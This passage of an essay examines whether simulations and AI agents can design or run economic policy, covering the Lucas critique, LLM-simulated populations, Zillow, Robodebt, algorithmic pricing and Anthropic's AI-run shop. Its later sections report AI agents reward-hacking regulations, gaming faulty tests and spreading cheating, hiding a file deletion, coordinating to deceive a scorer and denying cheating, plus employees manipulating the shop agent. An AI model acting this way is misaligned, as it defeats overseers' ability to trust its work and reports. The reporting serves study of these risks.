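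Koster and colleagues collected about 4,000 records of people playing under various rules and trained neural networks to predict each player's next contribution. The networks then served as virtual players, who voted for rules that paid them well relative to the coins they started with. A second program used reinforcement learning to find the rule that would win the most votes. New groups of people then played under this rule and a rival, and voted on which to play again for money.

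The learned rule won 66.2 percent of votes against equal shares, 60.8 percent against the libertarian rule and 54.5 percent against the liberal egalitarian one. When starting wealth was most unequal, it won 47.4 percent against the liberal egalitarian rule, which was not reliably different from half. It also won 62.4 percent against human referees who had trained for about an hour and earned money for each vote. The learned rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, except that it paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins.

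Koster and colleagues also trained a rule on simulated players who maximised their own earnings, as the workers in the AI Economist do. That rule gave most of the fund to the poorer players. When real people played under it, the richer ones soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, and 57.2 percent of people preferred the rule trained on imitations of people. The two rules did equally well when everyone started with equal wealth. The simulated players' goals evidently left out something that mattered to real players, even though deriving behaviour from goals is supposed to answer Lucas's critique.

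The virtual players probably succeeded because they were trained on data from people playing under many different rules, and because the researchers repeated the cycle with fresh human data. Their success is weaker evidence that simulated people can predict responses to a policy unlike any that people have experienced. The votes show only that people liked the rule, which might have won even if the virtual players had predicted contributions rather badly.

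*Deep mechanism design* later discussed a harder problem, that of shared resources such as fish stocks, which last only if everyone limits their catch. A planner could use rewards or penalties to encourage restraint. But in both of these systems, researchers had to train new players for each new world. With a language model, they can instead describe any policy and ask how it would respond.

### A hundred workers made from one language model

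*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the tax experiment this way. Llama 3.1, a small language model from Meta, played 100 workers whose incomes and occupations follow American census statistics. Each worker chooses how many hours to work, and another copy of the model, the planner, proposes tax rates. In the main comparison, the planner's schedule raised the welfare score by 93 percent compared with actual US rates, while a schedule based on Saez's approach raised it by 114 percent. According to the abstract, the planner improves on Saez, but in the detailed results the Saez schedules do better in both settings.

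The percentages refer to a score that the researchers defined. The researchers compared tax schedules with one another inside the simulation, but did not compare the simulated workers with real taxpayers. The workers also have limited independence, because the program tells them when working less has lowered their score and that they should therefore work more. The language model is thus largely moving towards the maximum of a formula.

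Karten and colleagues suggest that letting the workers elect a new planner each year mitigates the Lucas critique, because the rules then evolve with the economy. But changing the rules more often doesn't make people's responses any easier to predict, which is the problem Lucas raised.

### Predicting games that nobody had played

Manning and Horton (2025) ran a much better test of the Lucas case in *General Social Agents*. They started from a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. Someone who doesn't think ahead asks for 20, someone who expects that asks for 19, and so on. Of 108 students who had played the game, 62 percent asked for 17 or 18. OpenAI's GPT-4o, with no special instructions, asked for 19 in 87 percent of runs.

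Manning and Horton then gave copies of the model different instructions, such as to think between one and three steps ahead, and chose the mixture that best matched the students. They made a second mixture of agents, each told always to ask for its own fixed number. The second mixture matched the students perfectly, but it failed when the payoffs changed because its agents kept asking for the same numbers. The agents who thought ahead adjusted and came much closer to what people did. The number of steps people think ahead is more likely to stay the same when the rules change than a habit like always asking for 17, which is the kind Lucas warned about.

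Months later, Manning and Horton generated 883,320 new games by varying the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the conditions for winning it. They drew 1,500 at random and analysed 1,490 of them, using the choices of 4,249 paid participants who played one game each. Practically none of these games could have been in the model's training data, so it couldn't have copied published results. The table shows how much more probability the agents gave to the choices people actually made than other methods did:

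| Other method | Agents' advantage |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without instructions | 1.54 times |
| Cognitive hierarchy, a standard model of how far people think ahead | 1.48 times |
| Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best reply to the other's | 1.38 times |
| Treating every choice as equally likely | 1.22 times |

The last row helps in interpreting the others. When blind guessing gave a person's choice a 10 percent chance, the agents typically gave it about 12 percent, and both theories did worse than blind guessing. The choice the agents rated most likely was right 24 percent of the time, compared with about 9 percent for a random pick. The agents can therefore predict behaviour in unfamiliar games better than chance, but a planner who relied on them would often be wrong about what people will do.

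Manning and Horton argue that such agents are less open to the Lucas critique, and perhaps not open to it at all, because they can read a new policy and reason about its consequences. Their results support this for people's first reactions. But each participant played only once, with a 1 percent chance of a bonus that averaged $23, so participants had little reason to look for a clever strategy and no time to learn one. The results therefore don't cover slower responses, such as those of the drivers who took up to ten years to fill America's new highways.

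### Realistic answers can give the wrong effect

Most other studies check whether simulated answers look like human answers, but a planner needs to know how much behaviour will change. Suppose 60 percent of commuters take the bus, and a higher fare would reduce this to 50 percent. One simulation predicts 60 percent before the increase and 59 after it. Another predicts 70 and 60. The first is closer to the true figure at both fares, but it predicts a drop of only 1 percentage point, while the second correctly predicts a drop of 10.

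The problem also occurs in practice. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found only a weak correlation between how realistic simulated answers are and how accurately they reproduce the effects of an intervention. Choosing models and prompts for realism could make the estimated effects less accurate. The mismatch was larger for behaviour, which planners mostly want to know about, than for attitudes, apparently because the models infer behaviour from stated attitudes.

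Simulations can also produce effects that don't exist. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which reviews such comparisons, language models gave statistically significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that weren't significant in human samples, depending on the model. One likely reason is that simulated people are too alike, so even a tiny difference between two groups can be significant.

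*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that models reproduced several overall patterns in how people update their beliefs, but differed from people in how strongly they responded to the treatment. It recommends using models to screen ideas and human data to measure the size of an effect. In a study of healthcare decisions, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found that models matched people at some stages of moral reasoning but deviated systematically in the final, consequential decisions. The size of the response is often what a planner most needs to know. The engineer of the widened road needed a simulation to learn whether 50 or 500 people would switch to driving, since it was already clear that some would.

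### What the simulation holds fixed

A simulation escapes the Lucas critique only if the parts it holds fixed also stay fixed in reality. The AI Economist holds fixed the workers' goals and the actions open to them, and recomputes everything else, much as Lucas recommended. Koster and colleagues held fixed patterns learned from human play. A language model holds fixed what it learned from its training text, which is an unknown mixture of lasting human motives and of habits people formed under old rules. If the text describes how people behaved when a tax credit was permanent, the model may predict the same behaviour when the credit is temporary, or it may predict that people will hurry to use the credit before it expires. Its answers about permanent credits don't reveal which it will predict.

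Loopholes are even harder to predict. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* cites evidence that language models understate how much people differ and exaggerate the majority's view, but a single unusual person can find a loophole and tell everyone else. Optimisers search harder than imitators, but only among the actions their programmers gave them, and they were poor stand-ins for the rich players in Koster's game. A planner could reasonably use imitators to forecast the typical response and optimisers to look for weaknesses. The planner can close any loophole the optimisers find, whether or not a real person would have found it, but a failure to find one is only weak evidence that none exists.

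### A test that could settle it

To decide between the two sides, researchers would have to choose a rule that nobody has tried and record the simulation's forecast before any results exist. They would then randomly assign real people to the old rule or the new one, with enough money at stake to make loopholes worth finding, and let them talk to one another for several months.

The phone experiment in Nairobi came close to this design. If a simulated population had predicted how people would game the system more accurately than the researchers' own model did, that would have been good evidence for the method.

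Researchers also need a way to score the forecast. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes a measure called *completeness*, the share of a naive forecast's avoidable error that a model removes. For a planner, the natural naive forecast is that nobody will respond. On the widened road, that forecast misses 500 extra vehicles. A simulation that predicts 400 of them misses only 100, so the simulation's completeness is 80 percent if a perfect forecast was possible. Researchers should compare this score with those of an ordinary economic model and a simple extrapolation from past data, because a simulation adds nothing if it can't beat them.

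They should also calculate the score separately for small and large rule changes, and for the first week and the last. Lucas's followers would expect the simulation to do worst on large changes after people have had months to adapt. If its score holds up there, their objection would be wrong for that kind of policy.

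## What has happened when automated systems ran social processes

Companies and governments have put automated systems in charge of buying houses, collecting debts and setting rents without first running a test of this kind. Few of these cases had a recorded forecast or a randomly chosen comparison group, so they are weak evidence of how strongly people respond in general. But they are enough to judge roughly whether each case went wrong because the system relied on wrong facts, people responded strategically, or the system's objective was wrong.

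### Zillow and the sellers who knew more

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018 at prices based largely on its own valuation model. It planned to do light repairs and resell the houses within months. In November 2021 it closed the programme and announced that it would lay off about a quarter of its staff. The house-buying division had lost $422 million in the third quarter, including a $304 million write-down on houses that Zillow had bought for more than it now expected to sell them for.

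The economists' explanation is that sellers had information that the model lacked. In a made-up example, a house is worth $300,000, and the model's estimate is equally likely to be $20,000 too high or too low. Zillow offers $15,000 less than the estimate, and the owner will give up at most $10,000 for a quick sale. If the estimate is too low, the offer is $265,000 and the owner refuses. If it is too high, the offer is $305,000 and the owner accepts. Zillow loses $5,000 on every house it buys, even though the model's estimates are right on average.

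Sellers' knowing more than the model must have cost Zillow some money, but it doesn't explain the timing of the losses. Sellers had had that advantage since 2018, yet earlier in 2021, when prices were rising fast, the programme earned more per house than the company had planned. The losses came when price growth slowed. Rich Barton, the chief executive, blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices several months ahead, which would make the failure an error of fact. *The Wall Street Journal* reported another cause: managers who wanted to catch up with a rival had raised offers above what the model recommended. If so, the objective was also wrong, because the company was pursuing volume.

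Zillow's rival Opendoor faced the same kind of sellers. It bought about 15,000 houses in that quarter, against Zillow's 9,680, and lost only $57 million. But it lost more than $1.3 billion in 2022, after mortgage rates rose. Both companies did worst when the market turned, so forecasting errors probably caused most of their losses. Zillow is therefore a weaker example of sellers responding strategically than its popularity with economists suggests.

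### Robodebt's arithmetic

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to find people it had overpaid in welfare benefits. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office had only annual figures. The program divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

Suppose a woman is out of work for half the year, then earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other half. Her annual income is A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the program calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefit. It bills her A$5,850, although she reported her income correctly and owes nothing.

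A Federal Court judge found in 2021 that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people on this basis, and had collected about A$751 million. The government had conceded in an earlier case that averaging alone could not legally establish a debt. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned of this problem before the scheme began. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million in compensation.

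The calculation was wrong for anyone whose income varied, which was obvious from the arithmetic, and nobody had gamed the system. Better data would have fixed only part of the problem, because the government also lacked legal authority for what it was doing. Sorting failures by their effect on a forecast misses this legal problem, since a government can lack the authority to act even when its system is accurate.

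The scheme also lacked useful feedback. The government required people to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips from years before. If someone paid because she couldn't find the payslips, the government counted her payment as money recovered, just as if she had owed it. A controller that used repayments to measure success would have registered the scheme as working.

### Rents and petrol prices

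Pricing algorithms raise a different problem, because they can do what their owners want and still harm other people. The best evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues couldn't see which stations had bought the software, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020) they inferred it from sudden changes in how often and how quickly each station altered its prices.

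Adopting the software raised margins by an estimated 9 percent on average, but only at stations with local competitors. Where there were two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted it, but rose by 28 percent if both did. The lack of any gain at stations without competitors counts against the explanation that the software merely managed costs or demand better. The estimates depend on having correctly guessed which stations used the software.

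Fast pricing software can weaken competition. In a simple example, two fuel stations each sell 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents a litre, so each earns €100. If one cuts its margin to 8 cents and takes all the customers for a day, it earns €160. But if the other station's software matches the cut within minutes, the first still sells about 1,000 litres and earns only €80. The fast feedback that engineers value for correcting errors therefore removes the reason to lower prices.

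Many American landlords took pricing advice from the same company, RealPage, whose software used data from competing landlords. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that buildings using such software raised rents more in booms and cut them more in slumps, as one would expect from better forecasting. They also found signs of coordination, which they estimated added about $25 a month to the rent of each affected flat. In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers used a different method and estimated the cost at $70 a month. Both estimates depend on a model of what rents would have been under competition.

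Courts have not treated shared pricing software as illegal in itself. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled for Las Vegas hotels that had used the same pricing program, though the plaintiffs no longer claimed that the hotels had pooled confidential data. RealPage settled with the US Justice Department in November 2025 without paying a fine or admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to stop using competitors' private data to set current rents and to train its models only on private data at least a year old. By then, landlords and other defendants in a separate case had agreed to pay tenants more than $141 million. New York's ban on landlords using such software to coordinate rents took effect in December 2025, and a broader California law on shared pricing algorithms took effect in January 2026.

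For the landlords, nothing failed. For the public, the objective was wrong, and more accurate software would have made matters worse.

### Cash aid in Togo

In 2020 the government of Togo wanted to send money to its poorest people during the pandemic, but had no up-to-date register of them. Working with the charity GiveDirectly, it used satellite images to find the 100 poorest districts and mobile phone records to estimate which of their residents were poorest. The programme paid nearly 140,000 people through their phones.

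In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022), Emily Aiken, Suzanne Bellue and colleagues found that this method wrongly excluded 4 to 21 percent fewer poor people than the geographic methods the government had considered. But it wrongly excluded 9 to 35 percent more than methods that require a full register of households, which Togo didn't have. The programme therefore did better than the other options available in time, but it still missed many poor people, including those without a phone.

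It also avoided much of the strategic problem, because the phone records came from before the programme expanded and people couldn't change them to qualify. If the government had announced that it would use next year's records, people would have had the same reason to change their habits as the participants in Nairobi.

### An AI shopkeeper and its customers

The systems described so far each produced one kind of number. Current AI agents are language models that can take actions with software tools. They do a wider range of work, and people can argue with them.

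In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the office's messaging system. The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make it misbehave.

The shop lost money. Customers talked the agent into discount codes and into giving away items, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee pointed out that a 25 percent staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but was offering them again within days. The customers' behaviour was strategic and predictable, since they had nothing to lose by asking for a discount.

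The agent also lost money in ways unrelated to bargaining. It ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without checking the cost. Anthropic also suspected that training the model to be helpful conflicted with the goal of making a profit, since a shop can lose money by trying to please every customer.

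For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, showed the agent what it had paid for each item, and gave it better tools for research and for tracking customers. By December 2025 the business had expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared.

The company had also put a second AI agent above the shopkeeper as chief executive, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items halved. But the chief executive tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which gave up the whole price of an item instead of part of it. It approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. A planner who measured only discounts would have thought the problem was nearly solved. Anthropic noted that both agents ran on the same model, so the supervisor shared many of the shopkeeper's weaknesses.

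Requiring the agent to follow fixed procedures helped more. It had to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them. Prices and waiting times went up, but they became realistic.

The improvement is hard to attribute because the models, tools, instructions and customers' behaviour all changed. Anthropic says the customers had grown tired of pressing for deals and moved on to other tricks. Customers in a real shop, with real money at stake, wouldn't get bored. The second shopkeeper nearly signed an onion contract that a 1958 law forbids, and offered someone a security job below the minimum wage. An employee persuaded it, without evidence, that a vote had made one of his colleagues the head of the business. It was clearly better at ordinary trade, but customers who wanted to mislead it still could.

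Andon Labs ran the shop with Anthropic, and within a year the experiment had grown into AI-run stores and cafés, according to *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (Shopifreaks, 2026) reports that an AI agent at one San Francisco store advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. This is evidence of what such agents can now do, but not of whether the stores make money.

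### Agents that trade with one another

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents acted for both buyers and sellers. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and each received a budget of $100. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals with no human involvement. In the market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them.

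The company ran three more versions of the market at the same time. In two of the four, each person had an even chance of getting either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Because chance decided who got which, differences in the results should come from the models:

| Effect of having the stronger model | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more |
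| Price received as seller, same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid as buyer, same item | $2.45 lower |
| Rated fairness of deals, where 4 is fair to both sides | 4.05, against 4.06 |

The average price was about $20, so the stronger model was worth around 12 or 13 percent on each deal. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices.

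Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings support this, but the other evidence is less conclusive. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with the stronger one and 11 their results with the weaker one. A split at least that uneven would happen about a third of the time if people chose at random, but a sample this small could easily miss a moderate preference for the stronger model. All of them were colleagues who had volunteered, so there was little incentive for the agents to deceive one another.

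The cleverer agent's advantage came from haggling, and a market designer could reduce it. A second-price auction, for example, rewards honest bids, so a cleverer agent would gain little from its skill. The people who set the rules of a market for AI agents therefore partly decide how much it matters which agent a person can afford.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, appointed an AI system called Diella, previously an assistant on the government's website for public services, as minister for public procurement. Rama promised that Diella would make government tenders free of corruption, and said that decisions would pass to it step by step. The decree made Rama responsible for creating and operating Diella, so he still holds the legal authority.

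In December 2025 prosecutors obtained house arrest for the director and deputy director of the state agency that had developed Diella, on suspicion of rigging tenders. The case shows a weakness in the promise made for Diella. Software can't take bribes, but people still decide what a tender requires, what data the software receives and which version runs. Companies that used to bribe the official who scored the bids would have reason to approach those people instead. The case doesn't show that Diella malfunctioned or judges bids badly. Judging whether it works would require Albania to publish data on comparable tenders with and without it, including the number of bidders and the prices paid.

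### When the AI manager has its own score to raise

An AI system that acts as a planner, or on behalf of one, is also a participant in its developers' system, because they trained it by rewarding high scores. It may have learned to raise the score without doing the work, like the teacher in the multitask model of gaming. AI researchers call this *reward hacking*.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated settings in which a language model's score came from a law or regulation, in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. Of these, 32 reproduced real rules as they stood before regulators closed known loopholes. The model read the rules and the scoring system, proposed plans, and received rewards for those that scored well. Nobody told it to look for loopholes. Whenever it found one, the researchers' program added a rule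 against it and training continued.

On average, the trained model rediscovered 61 percent of the loopholes that regulators had later closed. Four other models found between 46 and 52 percent. Increasing the penalties in the scoring system up to twentyfold delayed the first discovery but hardly changed the total number of loopholes the model found. When Liu and colleagues asked the model to review its own plans, it identified only 37 percent of the loopholes. New rules often banned the wording of a plan but left the underlying gap open, so the model kept finding variations.

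Training contributed less than the headline figure suggests. Without it, the same model found 54 percent of the real loopholes when the researchers just asked it for many plans. In settings that moved the rules to invented worlds, the model found 61 percent without training and 52 percent with it. The real loopholes were also public knowledge, so the model may have read about some of them. A language model, rather than a court or regulator, judged what each plan would achieve. The study is good evidence that a capable model told to maximise a score will often propose a loophole, but weaker evidence that training on the score causes this.

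Liu and colleagues suggest that planners could also run such a model on a draft regulation before it takes effect, with human experts checking its output.

### Cheating that spreads

A large organisation run by AI would use many agents that read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on how reading other agents' work affects an agent's honesty. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that rejected correct code, and the instructions forbade the only way to pass it. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the fault.

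When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Among agents who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. When the instructions left that sentence out, 4 of 68 agents with nothing in the team's record cheated.

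Catching cheats did not stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 dishonest submissions, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves, even though the cheat was nearly always marked as rejected. Vaid offers two explanations: agents treat acceptance as permission, and the record shows them a method. The second explains why rejected cheats spread too. An organisation that stores rejected work where other agents can read it may therefore be teaching them how to cheat.

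Warnings worked better if they came early. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. When one honest agent posted a warning, 12 cheated, and when two did, 2 cheated. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was marked as accepted, 30 percent were cheating three rounds after the first agents had seen the planted cheat. If honest agents posted warnings, 12 percent were. When the agents in these networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 cheated.

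These rates come from a situation in which an honest agent is certain to fail the test, so a manager can't use them to estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the task.

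A real case looks similar but is harder to interpret. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board while looking for ways to deceive a test's automatic scorer. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already exploring how to cheat. If so, the board can't account for all the cheating among the agents that used it. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decided what each agent saw.

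### Comparing models

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often agents running on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. It averages the share of dishonest runs over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, described by Faisal, an agent had to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

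| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

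The differences at the top may be partly luck, since the range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large for luck to explain. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

A low score on one test doesn't guarantee a low score on another. Constantin (July 2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute had tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. A company choosing an AI manager should therefore test it on the job it will do, preferably in a team.

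Nobody knows how often agents cheat in everyday use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. Of these, 6 percent concern reward hacking and 43 percent concern agents that did more than they were asked to do. The site rates 3.4 percent of the incidents as severe and about 41 percent as harmless. The reports are unverified and come from people who chose to complain, and users wouldn't notice a successful cheat.

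### What economists and AI researchers infer

Some economists and computer scientists expect machines to make better decisions than existing institutions because those institutions often decide badly. Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues made the most careful case for this in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Using New York court records, they estimated that an algorithm deciding which defendants to release before trial could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in crime. They were right to compare the algorithm with real judges, but their estimates come from past cases and assume that police, prosecutors and defendants would have behaved the same under the algorithm.

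Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could make courts more impartial and help people get the public services they are entitled to, though he didn't propose replacing judges. After the first phase of its shop, Anthropic thought AI middle managers could plausibly appear soon, because the failures looked fixable and an AI manager would only need to match human performance at a lower cost. The second phase supports this view for routine trade, but not for situations where people try to mislead the manager. Anthropic sells these models, although it also published their failures in detail.

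Other computer scientists doubt that the faults can be fixed one at a time. Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) that systems that make decisions about people by predicting their future tend to fail in the same seven ways. These include gaming, a mismatch between what the system predicts and what the institution wants, and the lack of any way for people to contest a decision. Robodebt didn't predict anyone's future, but an effective right of appeal would have exposed its faulty arithmetic much sooner.

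The economist Daron Acemoglu thinks that AI companies may be building "distorted intelligence", which pursues measures that can't fully express what people want and so goes wrong in unauthorised ways. He wants to confine AI to safe uses and to have democratic institutions, not experts alone, decide the direction of the technology. The economist Joshua Gans reproduces and answers these arguments in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026). He agrees that a human always chooses the objective, and that people may not notice the biases this introduces. But he objects that confining AI this way would stop the experiments from which everyone learns, and would leave experimenting to a few. He would rather deal with AI's faults as they appear, as societies already do with people's faults.

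Gans is right that forbidding AI shopkeepers would have taught us little about them. His approach works best when mistakes are small, visible and reversible, as they were in Anthropic's office. Robodebt, by contrast, ran for about four years, and many of its victims paid the debts it claimed they owed. The comparison with people is also limited, because human managers differ from one another. If a thousand offices use copies of one model, a trick that works on one copy will probably work on all of them.

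Roger Myerson, whose work on auctions shaped mechanism design, is more concerned with who will give the orders. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Myerson (2026) points out that many of the people who direct resources in large organisations could work from home during the pandemic, because they received information and sent out decisions through a computer. AI can in principle learn any such job from enough examples of how experts respond. Earlier inventions such as the telegraph made these people more useful, and in the twentieth century they grew into a large, educated middle class that may have helped democracy to spread. Myerson fears that AI will reverse this, so that fewer people control larger organisations.

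Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also predict larger firms. Myerson's concern applies even if the AI managers do their work well. If they failed often, organisations would have to keep the people who now do those jobs, and those people can object to orders or refuse them.
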